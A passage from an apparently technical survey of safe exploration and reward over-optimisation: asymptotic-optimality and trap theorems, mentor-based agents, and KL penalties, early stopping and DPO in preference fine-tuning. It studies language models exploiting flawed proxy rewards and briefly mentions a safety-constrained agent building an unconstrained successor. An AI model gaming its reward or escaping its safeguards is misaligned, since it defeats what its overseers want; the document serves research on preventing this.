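An event stays accessible if a situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan would bring about the event within k steps with probability above ε. A program must be able to identify the situation from the agent's history, and k and ε must be the same every time. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of "destruction" open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes.

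They call an agent incapacitated if its destruction is no longer accessible. They reason that a capable agent in the real world nearly always has some way to destroy itself, as even a person with only a pen does. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. The definition also covers some agents in good condition. Suppose an agent makes more backups after each accident, so that the first accident has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it and each later one has half the chance of the one before. The agent has an 81 per cent chance of surviving them all, yet it counts as incapacitated because its chance of being destroyed eventually falls below any fixed ε.

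The theorem assumes No Heaven, meaning that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1. The agent can keep receiving individual rewards of 1, but not across nearly all of its horizon. An agent whose rewards stayed near-perfect forever would have nothing to gain from exploring.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan in a recurring situation n times and then never again.
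2. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent carries out the plan once more, and then pays 1 for ever. A program can compute this environment, so it belongs to the class.
3. The agent never carries out the plan again, so its experience is the same in both environments, and by No Heaven its value stays clear of 1. In the second environment, however, the best available value is 1 whenever a single action would complete the plan. For a one-step plan, this is every time the situation recurs. For longer plans, the same argument applied to the earlier steps shows that the agent keeps coming within one action of the end. The gap therefore doesn't close, and the agent isn't strongly optimal after all.
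4. A strongly optimal agent must therefore carry out every computable plan infinitely often in every recurring situation. If a plan destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With ε = 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he isn't asymptotically optimal, because an agent with that property has to keep testing even unlikely possibilities.

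For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only dangers that are available in a lasting fraction of all steps. Neither version applies to an agent that stops exploring, as AIXI may, and they may not apply to one that leaves its exploration to a mentor. Violating the No Heaven assumption doesn't protect the existing agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq), because they try everything anyway. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, where each square had a 20 per cent chance of being a trap with a reward of −30 for ever, all three explored until they fell into one.

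A more practical way around the proof is to narrow the class of environments. The proof only works if the agent takes seriously the possibility that one more attempt will lead to paradise. An agent that knows enough physics to rule this out has no reason to jump off a roof. Its guarantee then covers only the remaining environments, and someone has to justify excluding the others without trying them.

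The theorem is also about behavior in the limit. By the replacement argument in the second section, an agent could follow a safe routine for a trillion steps, then switch to Inq, and still be strongly optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an asymptotically optimal agent is dangerous during any period that people care about.

### When an agent can recover

Regret compares the agent with a policy that was optimal from the first step, whereas asymptotic optimality restarts the comparison at every step. The two agree in the long run if the agent can always get back to a good position. In Leike's definition of a recoverable environment, an agent follows any policy for t steps, however bad, and then acts optimally. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the agent's expected value from then on approaches what it would have been after t steps of optimal behaviour. The bad world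 of the two levers isn't recoverable, because these values are 0 and 0.5 for every t.

Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, the average regret per step of an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean goes to zero, provided its discounting is well behaved and its horizon grows more slowly than its age. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It applies to Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal in mean.

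Recoverability depends on the agent's horizon as well as the environment. Suppose a mistake takes ten steps without reward to repair, after which the agent earns 1 per step again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agent's value just after a mistake is 0.35 no matter how late the mistake happens, so the environment isn't recoverable. With discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon lengthens over time, so the value just after a mistake rises from 0.61 at step 100 to 0.995 at step one million.

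Bounds that give a rate depend on how long the agent takes to recover from mistakes. Leike cites one by Peter Auer and colleagues for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret after t steps is at most dS√(At), where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and d is the diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart, and it would be infinite if the environment had a trap. With 10 states, 2 actions and a million steps, the bound is about 71,000 for a diameter of 5. For a diameter of 1,000 it is about 14 million, which is more than the total reward the agent could lose.

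Other guarantees assume in different ways that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) lists periodic resets, connected states and, less obviously, judging the agent only on the states it actually reaches. By that standard, an agent that has entered a terrible state it can never leave counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

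Assuming recoverability is reasonable in a simulator, where a reset undoes everything, but elsewhere the assumption can fail badly. Cohen and colleagues contrast it with the assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that relies on normal noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that relies on ergodicity ignores the failures that matter most. They suggest that parents make recoverability roughly true for their children, who may break an arm while exploring but not a neck. Somebody would have to do the same for an artificial agent, and would need to know which of its possible mistakes are permanent.

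Recoverability also concerns only the agent's future rewards, not the harm it has already done. Suppose an agent treats one patient per step and earns a reward of 1 if the patient survives. After a patient dies because of its mistake, the agent can earn as much reward from later patients as it could have otherwise, so the environment is recoverable. An agent whose regret grows as √T could cause 1,000 avoidable deaths among its first million patients and 10,000 among its first 100 million, even though its average regret goes to zero. If its designers count each death as a loss at every later step, the environment is no longer recoverable and the guarantee does not apply.

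## Bounds for finite time when the learner can ask for help

An agent that can ask for help can learn about traps without falling into them. The theorem that an agent that explores thoroughly ends up destroyed or incapacitated applies to agents that explore without help. For agents with a helper, researchers have proved bounds that cover the whole run, including the early steps.

Michael Cohen, a co-author of that theorem, explained in *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* why it is hard to guarantee safety for an agent's whole lifetime. Even an agent that correctly interprets evidence about human values could receive observations that convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is always some chance that they will produce exactly those observations. So no agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. The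 problem presumably disappears in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner can allow for.

Cohen was happy to accept this risk. If 1,000 particular bits have to flip, and each flips independently with probability one in a million, the chance that all of them flip is 1 in 10^6,000. The post's main question was whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit. One commenter suggested a "probably approximately correct" bound, under which the agent is within ε of optimal by time T, except with a small probability that shrinks as T grows. Such a bound allows for cosmic rays, but it doesn't limit what the agent does before T. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a method called delegative reinforcement learning is "safe not just asymptotically".

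### Delegating to an advisor

The agent in Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, knows the reward of every state but not how its actions change the state. At each step it either acts or delegates. If it delegates, an advisor acts in its place, and the agent sees what the advisor did and what happened next. It starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. Under every hypothesis, the advisor must meet two conditions:

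- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the best long-run result still available.
- In every state, the advisor has a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

The second condition is undemanding, since an advisor who picks at random among the safe actions can meet it. The agent then works as follows:

1. It plans by Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis every T steps.
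2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the advisor might take the action under every one of them, the agent treats it as safe and takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it drew, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates if no action passes.

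In the previous section's two-lever example, suppose the untried, irreversible lever pays more than the safe one in the good world and ends all reward in the bad world. The advisor pulls it 10 per cent of the time in the good world and never in the bad world. The agent starts at even odds between the two worlds, with η = 0.01. Whenever it draws the good world, the best action is to pull the untried lever, but the agent delegates because the advisor would never pull that lever in the bad world. In the good world, the advisor pulls it after ten delegations on average. In the bad world, each delegation lowers the odds of the good world by a tenth, and after 44 the agent discards the good-world hypothesis and stops delegating. The agent never pulls the untried lever in the bad world, and it has a 1 per cent chance of missing the better lever in the good world.

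By discarding hypotheses, the agent avoids having to delegate every time an action is unsafe under some far-fetched one. But if it discards the true hypothesis, it may take a fatal action that is safe under all the others. Kosoy shows that the probability of discarding the true hypothesis, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most η(N − 1).

With rewards scaled so that 1 at every step gives a total of 1, the regret against the optimal policy is at most

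C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, t is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake can lose, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The last factor is 0.1 for a horizon of 10,000 steps, and falls to 0.01 only when the horizon is 10,000 times as long. For ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and C = 1, the other factors multiply to 134, so the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only for horizons longer than about 320 million steps.

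### Assuming the worst about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow far more general environments, including ones that depend on the entire history. Their agent has a mentor and holds beliefs about the environment and the mentor. It collects the most probable models of the environment until their combined probability reaches β, for example 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. To decide whether to ask for help, it samples one model of the environment and one of the mentor from its beliefs. If the expected value of following that mentor in that environment exceeds the pessimistic policy's value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

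This makes the agent avoid being the first to cause any event that a suitable program could recognise, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The reason is that its models include a twin of the true environment, which behaves identically until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. Until then, no data can distinguish the two. As long as the twin has more than 1 − β of the probability, it is among the models considered, and any action that would cause the event has a worst case of 0. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

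(1 − β)/w,

where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is one in a billion, limiting the risk to 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be 10^(−11). With β = 0.95 the bound is 50 million, which gives no information. Letting the mentor act alone for a while can raise w, but only so far. If the twin starts out a million times less probable than the true environment, that ratio stays the same until the event happens.

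This safety bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, but the results on performance and requests for help hold only in the limit. With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's and the probability of asking for help goes to 0, but neither result includes a rate of convergence.

The guarantee also depends on who takes the last step. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails 0.5. The agent learns to prefer heads, whatever the value of β. An observer will therefore eventually be 99 per cent sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen with the mentor alone. A sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the choice that takes the observer to 99 per cent, so the mentor probably will, in a situation that the agent's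 earlier choices created. Similarly, a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might do so after taking over from the agent.

Imitation avoids this problem but gives up the chance to outperform the mentor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model gives heads a 70 per cent chance and another gives it 50 per cent, the imitator picks heads 50 per cent of the time, picks tails 30 per cent of the time and asks for help the other 20 per cent. The paper also bounds the probability of an event under the imitator if that event is unlikely when the demonstrator always acts. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million models of the demonstrator, the imitator asked for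 help with about 4 per cent of the recommendations it had to make, or about 487 times in 32,768 steps. No client left the agency in any of the 20 runs.

Ebtekar and Cohen add a rate of convergence to the pessimistic approach. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their Golden Handcuffs agent considers rewards as low as −L possible. Once it has come to expect good rewards, it treats anything new as a bad gamble. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1. At step t, it also lets a mentor act for a while with probability t^(−1/3) so that it can learn. With γ = 0.9, mentors act for exploration about 19 per cent of the time around step one million and 0.5 per cent around step one trillion.

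This agent defers for safety at most L ln(1/w)/(1 − γ) times in expectation over its whole life, where w is now the prior probability of the true environment. For L = 10, γ = 0.9 and w = 1/1,000, that is about 690 times. The sum of its squared shortfalls against the best mentor grows at most roughly as T^(2/3), and all the constants in the bound are explicit. With a single mentor and the same values, the bound on the average squared shortfall drops below 1, the worst possible value, after about 110 billion steps.

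However, an L of 10 provides almost no safety. Ensuring that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does requires an L of at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is an unspecified constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L and the bound on safety deferrals. For a 100-bit program, L has to be at least about 10^30 even if C is 0. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that nobody can compute the agent exactly, that it avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs.

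### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a model of the environment. In each round, the agent sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken, and its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus its own.

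Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did for a similar input, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. (This L is unrelated to the one above.) The assumption isn't sufficient by itself. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, L = 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. With 1,000 questions in a million rounds, the agent has to guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections. Each wrong guess lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 0.000025 on average, but about 450,000 of them reduce the overall chance to roughly 1 in 80,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. They prove that in the worst case, as T grows, any agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe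 the mentor would have avoided.

The mentor's policy must therefore also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite VC dimension d and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. The agent weights the candidate policies by how well they have matched the mentor's answers and draws one to follow. If the mentor has never recommended the proposed action for a nearby input, the agent asks the mentor. Following a policy drawn this way keeps mistakes rare, and checking for a nearby input limits how much each mistake adds to the risk. With n = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01. It asks about 100,000 times.

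In general, the extra risk of catastrophe is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), times d, L, a factor for how concentrated the inputs are, and a logarithmic factor. The number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), with a constant that includes the n-th power of the largest distance between inputs.

These bounds cover only avoiding catastrophe. In the 2025 extension, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Russell and two colleagues also bound the reward lost in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then goes their own way, so falling into a trap counts as a loss. If the agent has only a small chance of ever departing from the mentor's path, it loses at most about that chance times T. The regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).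 Per step, again without constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Numbers describing a state | One million steps | One trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Each entry is both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the bound would be useless for an agent that compared raw images. The agent would need to compare much shorter descriptions in which similar situations are still close together.

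A bound on lost reward also doesn't prevent catastrophe by itself. In the first row, the agent may lose about 32,000 over a million steps, which would allow it to always enter a trap 32,000 steps before the end. The same algorithm also satisfies a separate bound on catastrophe, which rules this out. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) proves that in a simple control problem, regret can grow arbitrarily slowly while the worst deviation is unlimited. The controller with the smallest worst-case deviation can have regret that grows in proportion to time.

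### What the helper and the agent have to get right

Kosoy's guarantee is the strongest, since the agent approaches the optimal policy even if the advisor rarely acts optimally, but it also requires the strongest assumption about the helper. The advisor must never lose long-run value, and such an advisor is hard to find where inaction is itself dangerous. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy gives the example of an AI meant to stop other, unsafe AIs, which the advisor couldn't do alone, and mentions a version that allows the advisor a small chance of losing long-run value. Plaut and colleagues allow an imperfect mentor, but their theorem only keeps the agent's risk of causing a catastrophe close to the mentor's, so if the mentor's risk is 5 per cent, the agent's will be close to 5 per cent too.

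None of these methods requires the helper to recognise every dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that we might trust a mentor not to cause a complicated disaster by accident, even if the same mentor wouldn't foresee that disaster when watching an agent. Asking for help therefore demands less of the human than a scheme in which a supervisor has to step in.

The agent, however, has to know when to ask. For the Bayesian agents, the true environment must be among the hypotheses. If an unsafe action is safe under all of Kosoy's hypotheses, the agent takes it without asking. Cohen and Hutter can include every environment that a program could simulate, which makes this failure much less likely but makes the calculations infeasible. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is in the policy class and that there is a reliable measure of similarity between inputs. The measure doesn't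 have to be written down, but the agent must be able to tell how far a new input is from the ones it has asked about. In the 2025 paper's example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent that compares only sizes will treat the case as familiar and copy the wrong answer without asking. The paper calls reliable detection of unfamiliar inputs a major open problem.

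A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent can then learn cautiously near familiar inputs, but if every input is far from them, it can't explore safely and its average regret needn't go to zero.

### Limits in the length of the task

Some of these finite-time bounds still involve a limit, in the planned length of the task, T. The agent in the 2025 paper receives T in advance and uses it to decide what counts as familiar. With n = 1, an agent built for 1,000 steps treats a case as familiar if it is within about 0.03 of a known one, while an agent built for a million steps uses a distance of only 0.001. The total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's goes to zero as T grows and the agents built for it become more cautious, but not as any single agent runs, since the chance that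 it has already caused a catastrophe can't fall. Kosoy's agent likewise needs its threshold η and interval length set for a particular discount factor.

This still improves on asymptotic optimality, because each agent has a bound on its whole run, including the first day. But the theorems of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues leave some constants unspecified, so they don't give a number for a run of, say, one million steps. Cohen and Hutter's bound gives a number if you can state the prior probability of the twin environment, and that number is the same for a run of any length.

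## Stopping short on purpose: KL penalties and early stopping

Convergence helps only if the limit is good, and in preference fine-tuning it usually isn't. A language model that fully maximised its reward model's score would always give the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Because the score is a biased proxy for what people want, the reward model often overrates that answer. Developers therefore try to keep the language model away from this limit, mostly by subtracting a KL penalty from the score or ending training early.

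### What the penalised objective converges to

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the proxy reward of answer y, π_ref the reference policy and π the policy in training. The penalised objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), we can move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ).

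The terms π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so we divide them by their sum Z to get a proper policy,

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective is then β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_β. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) proposed this reading. Tomasz Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes the training as variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting another distribution to minimize its KL divergence from the posterior. The distribution here is over answers, whereas the Bayesian learners in earlier sections had beliefs about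 reward functions. The update treats the proxy reward as sound evidence, so if the reward is wrong, the update still follows Bayes' rule but relies on false evidence.

Suppose a flawed answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and a proxy reward of 10, while all other answers score 0. At the optimum:

| β | Probability of the flawed answer | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
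| 1 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.008 |

With β = 1, a model trained to convergence produces the flawed answer almost every time, even with the KL penalty. The flawed answer gets more than half the probability once its reward exceeds β ln 999, or about 6.9β. If its reference probability were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, that threshold would be 20.7β, only three times as high. A low reference probability therefore gives little protection against an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

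### Halting on the way or changing the destination

A KL penalty changes which policy is optimal, and training should then run until it reaches that policy. Early stopping keeps the original optimum but halts training before reaching it, so the resulting policy depends on the path training takes.

The difference shows up when the example also includes a good answer, with a reference probability of 0.1 and a proxy reward of 2. The penalised optimum gives the good answer at most 21 per cent of the time, whatever the value of β, because the flawed answer overtakes it as β falls. Without the penalty, suppose plain gradient ascent adjusts a separate number for each answer. The change to an answer's number is proportional to its current probability, so the good answer's number at first rises 18 times as fast as that of the rare flawed one. For a long stage of training, the model gives the good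 answer about 98 per cent of the time and the flawed one less than 0.1 per cent, and the flawed answer takes over only much later.

Early stopping does far better than any penalty here, but only because of the choice of optimiser. Natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how probable each answer is, passes exactly through the penalised optima, with β falling as training continues, so stopping it early gives the same policy as some penalty. In a real network, raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar answers, so neither calculation carries over directly.

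*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that stopping training at a chosen KL divergence is also a form of regularisation, but that the proof of convergence to the Bayesian posterior probably doesn't cover it. The paper treats such limit results as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured what happens as a model moves away from its reference policy. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

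They optimised using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy, the fitted gold scores were

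d(a − bd) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

By these formulas, a best-of-n curve that peaks at 4 nats returns to the starting model's score at 16 nats, and a reinforcement learning curve with the same peak does so at about 30. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

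Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy and would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that other kinds of error must be involved.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and the training algorithm already limited how far the policy could move in each step. The result shows that a penalty may do no better than early stopping, but it doesn't show that the two are always equivalent.

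### How far to go with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

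The two limits are easy to explain if true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of n answers is then about σ√(2 log n) better than average, and picking it requires a KL divergence of about log n nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The number of comparisons limits the gain in a similar way. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average, so no method can do better than picking the best of 2M answers.

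The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so the budget should about double, and the achievable gain increases by about 41 per cent.

In this model, exceeding the budget neither helps nor hurts, because the proxy is the correct average of the true reward given the data. The theory therefore explains why the gold score rises and where it should level off, but not why it then falls.

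Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, with noise-free labels and best-of-n, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, so those data can't separate the two. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. M explained only 57 per cent, which at least rules out gains proportional to the amount of data. All these tests selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

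### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that prevents the fall, given a bound on the proxy's error. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The total reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The angle between two directions measures how much the two reward functions disagree, and an angle of zero means they rank all policies in the same order.

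Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training starts by moving in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches a boundary, because no frequency can fall below zero, and has to move along that boundary. If its new direction is at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward can't fall as long as this sum is below 90 degrees.

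The developer can check this without knowing the true reward. The cosine of φ is the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance moved, divided by its greatest possible rate. Training should stop when this ratio drops below sin θ, which is 17 per cent for θ = 10 degrees and 87 per cent for θ = 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in many small simulated environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because the rule stops as soon as the reward under any function within the angle would start to fall, even though it would still be rising under most of the others.

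The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and data behind the proxy. For a language model, the developer would also have to estimate the frequencies from samples, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

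A KL penalty can fail even if the policy hardly moves from the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error, and ask how often very large errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x². An error above one million then has a probability of 10^(−12). A policy that raises this probability to 1 in 100,000, and otherwise copies the reference policy, increases its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. The true value barely changes because 99,999 answers in 100,000 are the same as before. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), raising the average proxy reward by 10 requires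 a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution, policies can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. The formula for the optimum also no longer applies, because the sum Z is infinite for every β.

The conclusion reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without bound. More optimisation is then always better, so whether to stop short depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as the size of the errors.

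To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to random text and to a chatbot's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also searched for text with an unusually high score, but producing the best example 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and the errors are probably not independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference fine-tuning has worked so far. A bounded reward function would rule out this particular failure.

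### When finite data cancel the penalty

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

r(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. DPO can therefore treat the policy as the reward model and fit it to the comparisons. With unlimited data from people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO reaches the same optimum as penalised reinforcement learning.

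With finite data, the KL penalty can lose its effect. If people prefer A to B 80 per cent of the time and the data contain three comparisons of the two, A wins all three with a probability of 51 per cent. When that happens, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy's odds of A against B increase, whatever the value of β, so a policy trained to convergence never gives B. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) attributes this argument to Azar and colleagues, who found that DPO overfits and neglects the KL penalty when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they also noted that a separate reward model regularises the result, and that DPO loses this benefit.

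Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a finite gap between two answers even if one of them always wins. In a common form of its loss with β = 1, if A beats B in three comparisons out of three, the odds of A against B are multiplied by 2.7. If A won 80 per cent of a very large number of comparisons, the factor would be 1.8. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues ran a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO could avoid overfitting.

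IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. As *Preference as Reward* points out, both probabilities can still drift far from the reference policy, shifting probability to answers that nobody compared. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace this to the data, because DPO's implicit penalty matches the true KL penalty only while the policy stays close to the one that produced the answers. When the policy moves further away, the implicit penalty can push probability towards answers outside the data. Their remedy gives more weight to comparisons of answers that the current policy is likely to produce.

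These methods also over-optimise in much the same way as reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to them, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### A reference policy that hasn't converged either

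Staying close to the reference policy makes sense only if that policy is safe. The reference policy also comes from training that stopped short. To save computing power, developers usually end pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while more training would still improve the model. Zhao (2026) discusses this as compute-optimal training in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning.

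Suppose a model's avoidable error is 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is its size and D the amount of training data, in suitable units, and training takes N × D units of compute. With 10,000 units of compute, a model of size 10 can train on 1,000 units of data, which leaves an error of 0.35, mostly due to the model's size. A model of size 100 can train on only 100 units of data and ends up much further from the error it would reach with unlimited data, but its error is 0.2. The developer therefore does better to train the larger model and stop sooner. Unlike in preference fine-tuning, the limit here is desirable, and the developer stops short of it only because getting closer would take too much compute.

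The result is an imperfect imitator of the people who wrote the text. Michael Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a KL penalty towards such an imitator is weaker than it looks. If a trusted person would never take some action, a penalty towards that person's own policy rules it out, because the KL divergence would be infinite. But a Bayesian imitator with limited data can't exclude the action. Suppose it assigns 99.9 per cent probability to a model in which the person never takes the action, and 0.1 per cent to one in which they take it half the time. The imitator then gives the action a probability of 0.0005, so taking it every time adds only 7.6 nats to the KL divergence, and a large enough reward outweighs the penalty.

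They suggest using the pessimistic imitator from the previous section instead, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives it, zero in the example. They prove that if this imitator is cautious enough, a penalty for departing from it is at least as strong as one for departing from the trusted person's behavior. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" with "Don't do anything I might never do". The drawback is that there may be no policy close to such a cautious imitator, and people may have to keep answering its requests for help.

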